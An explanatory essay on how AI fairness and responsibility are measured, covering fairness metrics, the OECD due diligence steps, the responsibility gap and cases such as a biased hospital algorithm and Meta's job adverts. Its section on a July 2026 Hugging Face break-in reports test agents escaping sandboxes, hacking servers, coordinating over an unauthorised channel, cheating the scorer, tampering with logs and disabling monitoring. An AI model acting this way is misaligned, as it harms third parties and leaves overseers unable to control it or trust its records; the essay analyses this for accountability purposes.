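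An ordinary cut-off breaks this rule. With a cut-off of 70%, an applicant who scores 70.1% always gets a loan and one who scores 69.9% never does. The lender could comply by deciding borderline cases by lottery, with the chance of a loan rising gradually with the score. Dwork and colleagues allow random decisions for this reason.

The main objection is that someone has to supply the measure d. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that justifying it is one of the most challenging parts of their approach, and suggest that a regulator or civil rights organisation might propose a measure for public debate. If employers have underpaid group B and the measure compares applicants by income, the lender may reproduce the pay gap in its loans by treating applicants with similar incomes similarly. A measure that corrected for the underpayment would give different results. Some American colleges make a similar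 correction when they add points to the test scores of disadvantaged students. Most of the moral disagreement is therefore about which measure to use, which the formula doesn't determine. The lender could also satisfy the formula by giving everyone the same chance of a loan, unless it is separately required to make useful decisions.

Individual fairness can also conflict with the group criteria. Hardt and colleagues show how to achieve equalised odds without retraining a model, by setting a different cut-off for each group and sometimes adding randomness. But if the cut-off is 70% in group A and 65% in group B, an applicant from group A and one from group B who both score 67% get different answers. Benítez-Peña and colleagues also describe the opposite problem, in which treating individuals consistently preserves inequality between groups.

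Another approach is to judge a decision by what caused it, but Hardt and colleagues explain that statistics may not reveal the cause. They imagine two models. One adjusts people's scores according to their group, which looks like profiling. The other uses only wealth, which differs between the groups and fully determines each person's chance of repaying a loan. Groups, scores and outcomes can follow exactly the same statistical pattern in both cases, so no test that uses only those three kinds of data can tell the cases apart.

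Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, therefore defined a decision as fair to a person if it would have been the same had she belonged to a different group. For an applicant in group B with data x, this means

P(approved if in group A | x, group B) = P(approved if in group B | x, group B)

where everything after the bar is what the lender knows about her. Calculating the left-hand side takes a causal model, a set of equations that describe how group membership and unobserved background factors produce things like income. The tester uses the applicant's data to estimate her background factors, changes her group in the equations, and recalculates the rest. Suppose she earns €30,000, and the causal model implies that she would have earned €35,000 in group A. The lender's decision is unfair to her if it would approve the second version of her and refuses the first.

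This test is more demanding than changing the group recorded on her form and leaving her income the same. Benítez-Peña and colleagues describe the simpler test as one version of individual fairness. Any model that isn't given the applicant's group would pass it automatically, even if the model penalised people for the language they speak at home.

The main objection to counterfactual fairness is that the data don't determine which imagined world is the right one. They don't show, for example, whether a loan applicant's parents would have lived in the same district, or whether she would have gone to the same school, if she had belonged to another ethnic group. Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, argue that the definition means nothing until one chooses which counterfactual worlds to consider and what makes them close to the actual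 one. Two testers with different causal models can therefore disagree about whether the same loan decision was fair.

Researchers also disagree about how much the counterfactual definition adds. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) argues that it is nearly equivalent to requiring equal approval rates. If so, the objections to equal approval rates would apply to it too. A reply, *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024), rejects the equivalence.

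### Unjust starting points

Critics object that fairness metrics take existing injustice as given. The lender satisfies equalised odds, but half as many people in group B would repay. If that is because employers underpaid them, the lender's accurate predictions also make it harder for them to get loans. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (Berk et al., 2017) makes a similar point about criminal records, which can reflect earlier unjust treatment by the police, the courts and other institutions. A model that uses these records may predict rearrest well partly because the injustice continues.

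The objection is strongest against equalised odds and predictive parity, because both use recorded outcomes to judge whether a decision was correct. The lender's 24-point gap in approvals would violate demographic parity whatever its cause. But closing the gap with loans that people can't repay would be a poor way to compensate them for low wages.

One reply is that a metric can help detect a problem without defining justice. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", but uses error rates to show whom a sentencing policy would harm. Likewise, the lender's equal error rates suggest that the approval gap comes from the difference in base rates rather than from worse predictions about group B, so anyone who wants to close the gap should look at wages and debts as well as the model.

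A case involving Facebook shows how a finding of unfairness can rest on both a statistic and a judgement. *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What "Fair" Means* (Napolitano, 2026) describes how the campaign group Global Witness measured who saw job advertisements not targeted at either sex. In France, women made up 93% of the audience for preschool teaching jobs and 6% of the audience for mechanics' jobs. Meta, which owns Facebook, said that its algorithms try to reach the people most interested. The numbers alone couldn't show whether that was a good enough reason. France's equalities regulator considered the defence and, in October 2025, found the system discriminatory.

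Choosing a metric is also a moral decision. Napolitano imagines an employer with 100 applicants from each of two groups, with 50 qualified applicants in the first group and 20 in the second. Recommending 30 applicants from each group gives demographic parity. Recommending 40 qualified applicants from the first and 16 from the second gives equal opportunity, because 80% of the qualified applicants in each group are recommended. She argues that the choice depends on what kind of society people want. The draft European standard on bias accepts that developers can't optimise every metric at once.

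### When treating groups alike is the mistake

The lender's tests are hard to apply to a chatbot that answers open-ended questions. There is often no approval to count and no later outcome to check, and the conversation may mention a group the user doesn't belong to. Developers have therefore tended to use a simpler test, changing the group named in a question and checking whether the answer changes.

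Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, argue that this test often rewards the wrong behaviour. A model that said men and women faced the same military fitness requirements was treating the sexes alike and getting the facts wrong. They found that 32 of 37 earlier sets of fairness tests treated any difference between groups as a fault. They wrote eight new sets of 2,000 questions each. The right answer distinguishes between two groups in half of the questions and treats them alike in the rest. One question asks whether a member of the Lakota tribe or a white American should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume party.

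Four of the tests are descriptive and depend on facts, such as American law. The other four are normative and depend on stated values, for example that it is worse to call a Muslim a terrorist than to call an atheist one. A developer may be able to correct a factual mistake by giving the model access to reliable sources, but a disagreement about values requires someone to decide which values the model should follow.

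Wang and colleagues use two scores:

difference awareness = correct distinctions / questions that call for a distinction

contextual awareness = correct distinctions / (correct distinctions + distinctions drawn where groups should be treated alike)

Suppose a model correctly distinguishes between groups in 600 of the 1,000 questions that require it, and wrongly distinguishes between them in 300 of the 1,000 that don't. It scores 0.60 for difference awareness. It scores 0.67 for contextual awareness, because 600 of the 900 distinctions it made were correct. Random guessing would score a third on both. A model that always treated groups alike would score zero for difference awareness, although it could get a perfect score on many of the older tests.

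In late 2024 Wang and colleagues tested ten language models. Two of them, Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o, scored at least 0.95 on existing fairness tests but rarely exceeded 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. Telling models to avoid bias usually made difference awareness worse. For example, a model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation might then say that neither sex was. Prompts that encouraged distinctions also led models to draw them where they shouldn't.

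Later work suggests that models may contain more information about group differences than their answers show. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the four normative tests on ten models, including newer ones such as GPT-5.6-Luna and Kimi-K2.6. They suspected that models default to equal treatment because it is an easier rule to apply. Their method has the model decide whether the situation justifies treating the groups differently before it answers the question. This produced higher difference awareness than any of four other prompting methods in 28 of 40 combinations of model and test.

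They also switched off the internal units most associated with recognising differences in some of the models. This lowered difference awareness by 17% on average, much more than switching off random units did. The result supports the view that the models have the ability and don't always use it. The prompt's success is weaker evidence, because asking whether groups should be treated differently may encourage a model to say yes, and the difference awareness score alone doesn't penalise it for saying yes too often. Zhang and colleagues also found that giving a model the correct answer to the first step did not always improve its final answer.

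Both studies rely on multiple-choice questions, which may not predict how a model writes a reference letter or advises a manager. Some of the answers counted as correct are also disputable. In one test, the model chooses whether employers should make a greater effort to recruit black Americans or white Americans to particular occupations, and the correct answer is "black Americans" where they are underrepresented. Someone who opposes affirmative action would mark that answer wrong. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and advise users to choose the tests that suit their purpose and values instead of averaging all eight.

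## How is AI judged responsible?

Someone has to choose the lender's fairness test, set its cut-off and deal with the people who were wrongly refused. Judging whether whoever does this acted responsibly requires evidence of their conduct, including what they knew at the time and what they did when something went wrong. People use the phrase "responsible AI" in at least three ways, which tends to obscure the need for this evidence.

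### Three uses of one phrase

The umbrella sense of "responsible AI" covers every desirable property of a system, and the narrow sense covers responsible conduct by people and organisations. People also use the term in a third sense, to describe the AI itself as responsible, for example when they praise a chatbot for refusing to help with a crime.

AI can be responsible but unfair in the narrow sense of "responsible", but not in the umbrella sense, which includes fairness. A lender might test its model on both groups, listen to applicants and fix every problem it finds, yet discover a year later that the model treats one group worse. Something similar happened in Amsterdam with a tool for screening welfare applications. AI can also be fair without being responsible in the narrow sense, because a lender that tests nothing may end up with a fair model by luck.

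In *Unravelling Responsible AI*, Reyes-Cruz, Perez Vallejos and colleagues (2025) studied how academics use the phrase "responsible AI" by reviewing existing research reviews. They searched four databases for reviews published between 2013 and May 2024 that mentioned both AI and responsibility. Of the 555 papers that remained after removing duplicates, they excluded 406 based on titles and abstracts, 124 after a closer look, and 13 after a full reading, which left 12.

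Five of the 12 reviews did not define responsible AI or responsibility in connection with AI. Reyes-Cruz and colleagues cite an earlier survey with a similar result, in which only five of 254 papers specifically addressed the definition.

The 12 reviews used "responsible" and "responsibility" with five meanings. In some reviews, the words meant accountability, especially for systems that act without a human in the loop. In others, they meant a company's commitment to society, or a set of principles and practices for developers. A fourth meaning concerned users, who should learn how AI works and use it "responsibly", though the reviews seldom explained what that involved. The fifth concerned motives, such as someone's personal or professional reasons for following the recommended principles.

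The twelve reviews, on subjects as different as dentistry, auditing and teaching AI to children, show that readers can't assume "responsible AI" has a shared meaning. They can't show how common each meaning is. Reyes-Cruz and colleagues recommend that writers define the term, and suggest replacing it with expressions such as "AI made responsibly", which don't imply that the software is the responsible party.

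### Six steps, and the evidence for each

The OECD turned the narrow sense into a procedure in its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, published in February 2026. Due diligence means the work a company does to find, prevent and repair harms connected with its business. The voluntary guidance addresses companies that supply data, money or equipment for AI, companies that develop or operate it, and companies that only use it, such as banks. It has six steps, which a company should keep repeating.

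The first is to build responsible conduct into the company's policies and management. The OECD recommends making senior managers responsible for due diligence and setting limits on the risk the company will tolerate. At the invented lender, an investigator would look for board minutes, a named manager and written limits, such as the largest gap in error rates between groups that the bank will accept. The investigator would also look at staff incentives, because the policy probably has little effect if loan officers earn bonuses only for the number of loans they make.

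Next, the lender has to find out whom its system could harm. The OECD lists credit scoring among potentially high-risk uses, so the lender could not reasonably skip this step. It should rank the possible harms by likelihood and severity. Severity depends on how grave a harm is, how many people it affects and whether it can be undone. Of the lender's 2,000 applicants, 90 would have repaid but get no loan, and 110 get loans on which they will default. The second harm is only slightly more common but may be much harder to undo. Good evidence for this step would include error rates by group and notes of meetings with applicants or consumer organisations, all dated before the launch.

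In the second step, the company also works out how it is connected to each harm, because this affects what it should do. A company that causes a harm should stop and remedy it. One that contributes to one should end its contribution, remedy its share and press the others involved to act. One that is only linked to the harm through a business partner should use its influence on that partner.

Whether a company could have foreseen a harm can decide which category applies. In one of the OECD's examples, a company sells worker-monitoring software to a firm with a record of unlawful union busting, and the firm uses it to identify and dismiss suspected union organisers. The seller contributed to the harm because the software's intended use made harm likely and the buyer's record made it more likely. In a second version, a university gets the software for a productivity study and then also uses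 it to monitor its own staff without their consent. The seller did not substantially facilitate this harm because neither the customer nor the stated purpose gave it reason to expect such use.

The third step is to stop, prevent or reduce the harms. The most convincing evidence would be a decision that had a downside for the bank, such as delaying a launch. The OECD also suggests a response plan that sets out in advance who can make which decisions, and strict conditions for restarting a model that has proved capable of harm.

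In the fourth step, the company checks whether its measures worked. The lender would compare error rates after the launch with the limits it set in the first step, and might ask an outside auditor to do the same. A record that staff attended fairness training would be much weaker evidence that the measures worked.

Fifth, the company should tell people what it found and did. The public might get a report on the main risks and the bank's response to them. A refused applicant needs to know the main factors in her own case, in terms she can understand and challenge.

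The last step is remedy, which aims to put a person in the position she would have been in without the harm. Suppose the lender wrongly refuses someone a loan of €10,000 at 5% interest, and she borrows elsewhere at 9%. She pays about €400 more in the first year, which the lender could refund. If she lost the chance to buy a house, money might not be enough. An investigator would ask how many complaints the lender received, how many it upheld and what remedies it gave.

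People who get no answer from a multinational company can complain to a National Contact Point, an office that promotes the OECD's standards for multinationals and handles complaints under them. It offers mediation and must issue a final statement. Mediation is voluntary, so a company that refuses to take part is more likely to be criticized than forced to act.

### Two banks with the same model

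A company could accept all six steps and still not make clear who should do what. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which covers models that can do many different tasks, such as those behind chatbots, is more precise about this. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, the code is voluntary, and developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Commitment 8 applies to developers whose models pose "systemic" risks, which are roughly risks of very large-scale harm.

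The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) divides risk management into four roles. Risk owners, the executives who run research or products, manage the risks their own work creates. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them and must not run the activities that create the risk. A board committee or similar independent body oversees the whole process. The head of internal audit typically fills the fourth role, assurance, with outside help where appropriate, and reports to the board on whether the process is adequate.

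Developers must also provide the people in these roles with staff, money, computing power and access to information. This matters because a risk officer can do little without seeing the test results. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) links these arrangements to practice in other safety-critical industries. It includes a checklist for the four roles, which it describes as the part of Commitment 8 most in need of clarification.

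The code does not cover an ordinary loan model, but a bank could borrow the roles. Imagine two banks that use identical models and get identical error rates:

| | First bank | Second bank |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | The head of lending approved the launch after seeing results for both groups | Staff installed the model with the seller's settings, and nobody signed off |
| Monitoring | The chief risk officer checks error rates every quarter and can suspend the model | The lending team checks its own model when it has time |
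| Oversight | A board committee reviews the model twice a year | The board has never discussed it |
| Assurance | Internal auditors repeat some of the tests | Nobody repeats them |
| Refused applicants | They get the main reasons and can ask a person to reconsider | They get a standard letter |

Robustness and fairness tests would give the same results for both models, but only the first bank has good evidence that it acted responsibly. The difference might not show in an ordinary year. If a recession made both models less accurate, the first bank would probably notice within months, while the second might find out only when borrowers stopped paying.

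Appeals can also change the system's overall results. Suppose 30 of the 90 people whom the first bank wrongly refused appeal and get their loans. The share of creditworthy applicants who end up with a loan rises from 90% to 93.3%, though the model hasn't changed. But if 27 of the 30 belong to group A, perhaps because its members have better access to advice, the share becomes 94.5% in group A and 91% in group B. Appeals are a sensible safeguard, but in this case they would mean the bank no longer met equal opportunity. A responsible bank would therefore monitor its appeals as well as its model.

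### Can good process hide bad results?

OECD Watch, a network of civil society organisations that campaigned for a stronger text, values the six steps and their emphasis on consulting the people affected. It criticises the guidance for three gaps, some more convincingly than others.

Its main criticism is that the guidance does not set out the wide range of harms AI can do to people and the environment. The OECD left the choice of risks open so that the guidance would not go out of date, and expects each company to identify its own priorities. That may work for a company that wants to find its risks, but it lets a reluctant company overlook the awkward ones. An open-ended list with worked examples could have reduced this problem without going out of date quickly.

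OECD Watch also objects that the guidance does not single out governments as users of AI, including repressive ones that may misuse it. This objection is only partly fair, because the OECD tells companies to avoid contributing to the repression of peaceful protest and to consider leaving places where they cannot respect human rights.

The third criticism is that the guidance only hints at the weaknesses of other AI laws and standards, particularly on consulting people and providing remedies. The OECD says other frameworks cover these two subjects less fully, but doesn't name them. One clue is in its tables of related provisions, which list 18 frameworks for the first step but only seven for remedy. The seven don't include the EU's AI Act or NIST's risk framework.

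A wider objection to any standard based on procedure is that a bank could complete every step, keep excellent records and still refuse people it should accept. Reyes-Cruz and colleagues report a concern that responsible AI may become a checklist exercise. Under the criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), for example, graders judge whether an AI company has a strong risk culture by looking in its published safety framework for a commitment to build one, or for components such as training and safety drills. A company can therefore get credit for a promise. Commitment 8 suggests better indicators, such as anonymous surveys showing that staff are comfortable raising concerns.

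One reply is that good procedures include checking results. The OECD expects companies to show progress against "outcome-oriented and time-bound targets", and the fourth step of its due diligence process includes audits of what they achieved. But it expects improvement rather than perfection, and does not require a company to resolve every problem at once. A bank could use this to defend years of little improvement in its figures, though the defence would become less convincing each time it missed a deadline it had set itself.

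Another reply is that results alone don't show whether a bank was careful or lucky. The second bank's figures are as good as the first's, but its managers don't know why, and a rare, serious harm may not appear in any figures until it happens. Procedures also matter directly to a refused applicant who wants a person to look at her case.

These replies show that evidence about procedure is relevant to responsibility, but not that the procedures reduce harm. Reyes-Cruz and colleagues conclude that researchers have not yet shown that responsible AI brings about the changes its supporters expect. Until someone compares companies that follow these procedures with similar ones that don't, a bank's due diligence is much better evidence about its managers than about its model.

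### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers doubt that assigning roles carefully can always identify someone to blame. In *The Responsibility Gap*, Andreas Matthias (2004) started from the common view that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control it well enough. The makers and operators of a learning machine cannot, even in principle, predict everything it will do after it has learned from new experience. Matthias concluded that nobody may be responsible for some of the harm these machines do. He thought it unrealistic to stop using them, so society would have to face the gap.

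Suppose the lender's model keeps learning after launch and begins to refuse people who apply after midnight, many of whom are nurses on night shifts. The model learned this rule because its data happened to contain several defaults by people who applied late at night, and no programmer wrote the rule or manager approved it.

The most common answer is that people can be at fault without foreseeing the exact harm. An owner who knows her dog bites can be at fault even if she couldn't know whom it would bite. Similarly, the lender could not have predicted the midnight rule, but it could have predicted that a model left to learn without oversight would eventually pick up some bad rule. It was at fault for releasing the model without adequate monitoring. This answer seems right for most present systems, whose typical failures are well known. It works less well when the harm is of a new kind, or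 when a hundred people each made a small, reasonable contribution to it.

Lawmakers can deal with some of the remaining cases through strict liability, which requires a company to pay for harm even if it took every reasonable precaution. The nurses would get compensation without having to prove that anyone was careless, though strict liability doesn't settle who deserves blame.

Another approach is to design systems so that the gap does not arise. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two conditions. A system should respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and its behaviour should be traceable to at least one person who understands both what the system can do and their own responsibility for it. On this view, the lender should not have launched the model if it had no such person.

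In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard denied that the gap exists. He argued that people hold one another responsible in several ways, and that some of these remain available when a machine behaves unpredictably. The lender's managers, for example, can owe the nurses an explanation and a change of practice even if none of them deserves punishment.

Matthias's argument is strongest if responsibility means blame for a particular outcome. It is weaker if responsibility means foreseeing, preventing, answering for and remedying harm, because people can answer for and remedy even a harm that nobody could have foreseen.

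### The break-in at Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 tested these answers in practice. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was evaluating the hacking skills of AI agents, which are programs that use a model and tools to carry out tasks with little human direction. The agents escaped their isolated test environments and used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, gives OpenAI's account). Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to California's complaint, about 700 agents took part in the intrusion, which lasted roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face found that the intruders had accessed five customer datasets.

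METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, jointly investigated the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their findings. About 1,200 agents in separate test environments had communicated through a channel that OpenAI had not authorised. Within four hours they developed a way to cheat on the test. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs.

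This looks like an example of the responsibility gap Matthias describes. As far as is known, nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and it would have been hard to predict that they would organise themselves this way.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, nevertheless sued OpenAI on November 16, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of the company's poor security practices (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). He alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, monitored its experiments inadequately and misled the public about safety. As in the dog owner's case, Bonta doesn't need to show that OpenAI could have predicted this particular attack if he can show that it knew its agents sometimes escaped and did too little about it.

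The judgment depends largely on what OpenAI knew before July. According to Xinhua, the complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during tests, but had told the public about only 27 cases. If many of those incidents came before the break-in, they are strong evidence that OpenAI had been warned. Later incidents would be better evidence of whether it has since fixed the problem. Boone reports that the complaint also cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents it used internally could disable monitoring, and the same distinction applies to that evidence. The gap between 80 and 27 is relevant to OpenAI's honesty whatever the dates, provided both figures count the same kind of incident.

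OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* supports this, mentioning similar incidents at Anthropic and dozens more that METR documented across the major companies. But the reply may hurt OpenAI as much as it helps, because an escape was easier to foresee if the whole industry knew that agents escape from test environments. Pusateri's point would work better as an argument for investigating the other companies too.

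OpenAI's conduct after the incident looks better when judged by the OECD's steps. It published technical reports and said it was isolating its tests more strictly, limiting internet access and adding monitoring. It also let three outsiders investigate under certain conditions. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI, according to their opening statement, which beSpacific (2026) reposted. They stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. A commenter on the LessWrong page for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* still objected that OpenAI had demanded very restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted the kind of access that American transport investigators have after a crash. METR has called for companies to log such incidents and for independent researchers to investigate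 the most serious ones, or at least review the companies' own investigations.

The same page describes an agent that identified another agent's activity as malicious and took no part in it. One reader suggested honouring it by name. The agent's behaviour might count as responsible AI in the third sense of the phrase, and developers have good reason to want more agents like it. But only people at OpenAI, not the agent, can compensate Hugging Face or explain why the test environment was insecure.

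Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations. He also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the penalties would total only $400,000. The total might be much larger if the court counted violations another way, such as by the number of people misled.

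Both defendants are organisations, so a ruling against them would not necessarily establish which people failed. To identify them, an investigator would need to find out who approved the experiment, who was monitoring it, and whether that person had the independence and authority to stop it.

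## Can a system meet one standard and fail another?

No test of a model's accuracy or fairness could settle the lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in, because the lawsuit is about OpenAI's conduct. A system can also meet one standard and fail another. A hospital tool made accurate predictions but was unfair to Black patients. In a fictional example, a machine passes a fairness audit but kills people. Amsterdam took great care over a welfare tool, but in live use the tool proved neither fair nor useful.

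### An accurate prediction of the wrong thing

Many American hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals use software to choose the patients. By industry estimates, hospitals and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used.

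The tool used a year of a patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs, to predict the cost of the patient's care the following year. Race was not one of its inputs. The hospital in the study automatically selected patients for its programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015 with the patients' actual costs and health.

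Their test was a form of calibration. If R is the score and Y is the outcome that matters, an unbiased tool should satisfy

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, white]

which means that Black and white patients with the same score have the same outcome on average. If Y is cost, the tool very nearly passes. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients' care cost $35,541 on average and white patients' care cost $34,059. If Y is illness, the tool fails. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, anaemia and kidney failure than white patients with the same scores.

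Both results can be true because American health care spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Across the whole sample, Black patients had 58% more active chronic conditions than white patients, but their care cost only 12% more. Everyone in the study had insurance, so other obstacles must explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several, including transport, the demands of jobs and child care, patients' distrust of the health system, and doctors' attitudes to Black patients. Predicting cost more accurately would not have helped, because the predictions would have reproduced the spending gap more closely.

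To estimate how many people this affected, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They replaced healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. The share of Black patients among those selected automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A real tool would probably raise the share by less, because the simulation used the illnesses that patients turned out to have, which aren't available in advance, and it never moved a sick white patient up the list.

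A second experiment is a better guide to what a developer could do. The researchers trained three new models in the same way, without race as an input, and changed only the outcome that each model predicted. They then looked at the 3% of patients with the highest scores:

| What the model predicted | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
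|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target from total cost to chronic conditions required no special fairness technique and nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the group. The new model was worse at finding expensive patients but better at finding ill ones, which presumably matters more in a programme for people with complex illnesses.

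The doctors' review had little effect on the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who actually joined the programme. If the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3%, and the difference could easily be chance. Choosing those with the most predicted chronic conditions among patients with similar scores would have raised it to 26.9%. Administrative rules also affected who joined, so the doctors may not be the only reason the bias remained. Still, a lender that relied on loan officers to correct a biased model might find that they also made little difference.

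The tool was unfair at more than one hospital. When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated their analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients across the country. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same risk scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a target that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They planned to develop this into a later version of the tool.

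It is harder to judge whether the manufacturer had acted responsibly before then. Predicting cost was standard practice. The Society of Actuaries had compared the ten most widely used tools, including this one, by how well they predicted cost, so an auditor using the industry's measure would have found nothing wrong. But researchers had known for at least two decades that the health system spent less on Black patients with the same needs, so anyone who asked what cost left out could have foreseen the problem. The manufacturer did at least respond well to the finding. It confirmed the result on its own data and worked on a remedy.

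### Job adverts that reach mostly one sex

Facebook's system for delivering job adverts also relies on a convenient substitute. It learns from users' clicks, according to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*. Clicks may be a reasonable guide to who will look at an advert, but not to who would want or suit the job, and a woman can't click on an advert for a mechanic's job if Facebook never shows it to her.

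Global Witness collected the French figures as part of a larger test in 2022 and 2023, when it placed adverts for real jobs in several countries. Across these countries, men received 90.9% of the adverts for typically male jobs and women received 78.6% of those for typically female jobs.

These percentages are far from demographic parity, but they don't show how many women wanted to be mechanics. If 6% of the people looking for mechanic jobs were women, an audience that was 6% female might satisfy equal opportunity. Global Witness could not check this, because outsiders can't see which users would have been interested in an advert they never received.

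The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights dealt with this gap through the burden of proof. Prakken d'Oliveira, the complainants' lawyers, summarise the reasoning in *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination*. Showing job adverts to users is a service under Dutch equal treatment law, so the Irish company that runs Facebook's adverts in Europe may not discriminate by sex in providing it. The Institute accepted that the test results created a presumption of indirect discrimination, in which a rule or practice that looks neutral puts one sex at a disadvantage. Meta then had to refute the presumption, and in February 2025 the Institute ruled that Meta had not done so.

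One of Meta's two main defences was that it does not let advertisers target job adverts by sex. *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* (Dotto, 2025) reports that this is true in many countries, including the Netherlands and France. But the defence does not address the complaint, because the advertiser in the test had not targeted anyone by sex. The difference arose when Facebook's system chose whom to show the adverts to, and Meta acknowledged that a user's sex could be part of that choice.

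The other defence was that the system follows people's interests. Napolitano reports that Meta, in its case before the French regulator, compared this to a sports brand advertising in a sports magazine instead of a gardening one. The comparison has some merit, because even a perfect prediction of interest would probably produce uneven audiences for some jobs. But anyone can pick up a sports magazine, while a Facebook user doesn't choose which job adverts she sees and has no way of knowing which ones she missed. The French regulator found indirect discrimination and recommended that Meta take measures to prevent it. Meta rejected the ruling, according to NDTV's *Meta Rejects French Rights Watchdog's Ruling Against Algorithm*.

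The Dutch decision concerns Meta's conduct as much as its algorithm. The Institute held that Meta had a duty to monitor how far its system reinforced stereotypes and to act against this, but had not shown that it did so. Meta had reason to know of the risk. Dotto reports that it modified the algorithm for housing, employment and credit adverts in the United States after lawsuits over them. A spokeswoman for Global Witness called it "outrageous" that the company had not made the same changes everywhere. The ruling is not legally binding, although a court would have to consider it if the case went further.

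Neither case suggests that the system was unstable. It may have delivered adverts very reliably to people likely to click on them, though nobody outside Meta can confirm this. Similar patterns appeared in several countries, so they are unlikely to be an accident.

### The mulching machine

*A Mulching Proposal* (Keyes, Hutson and Durbin, 2019) describes an imaginary system that, unlike Meta's, passes its fairness test but is still indefensible. The satirical paper is about Logan-Nolan Industries, a fictional company that turns elderly people into food. Its algorithm uses social media and communications data to find people with few social connections, then examines their photographs to pick out those who look over 60. Drones take these people to a processing centre.

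The paper then applies fairness, accountability and transparency, a popular framework for ethical algorithms. The researchers first audit the algorithm on 900 people and find that it selects white men who are not transgender far too often. It selects 44.6% of them, but only 0.7% of non-binary Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders. The company responds by collecting data on 3,000 more people, mostly from the groups that the algorithm had selected too rarely. Selection rates for the 30 combinations of race and gender now lie between 41.2% and 56.9%, and the researchers declare the results far fairer.

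The improvement comes from killing more people, since the rate for white men stays at 44.6% while the rates for the other 29 groups all rise. If the groups were the same size, the overall rate would increase from 9% to about 50%. Demographic parity does not measure this increase because it only compares the groups' rates with one another. The audit also contains a mistake that real auditors could make. The researchers say they will check whether errors are evenly spread, but their tables show only the share of each group that the algorithm selects.

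For accountability, a drone gives each person ten seconds to say whether the selection is wrong, and connects anyone who objects to a human operator. Relatives have 30 days to appeal afterwards. If the appeal succeeds, the company can't return the victim, so it offers the relatives another elderly person at a discount. For transparency, the drone lists the variables behind the decision and the person's score on each, and the company lets outside researchers examine its software without fear of a lawsuit.

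At the end of the paper, Keyes and colleagues use imaginary critics to state the point of their satire. The critics complain that the audit treats every problem as a fault in the data or the deployment, and never asks whether "murdering the elderly might be morally obscene in principle". They add that researchers who help such a company improve its algorithm give it scientific approval.

The satire is strongest against fairness metrics, because the rates in the audit really are much closer to equal under the ordinary meaning of demographic parity. The mockery of accountability is less damaging, because nobody who took accountability seriously would be satisfied with ten seconds to appeal against their own death. Almost any safeguard can be parodied by imagining people who apply it in bad faith. Researchers who study fairness could also reply that they meant the equal-rates test to reveal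 one kind of wrong, not to justify whatever a system does.

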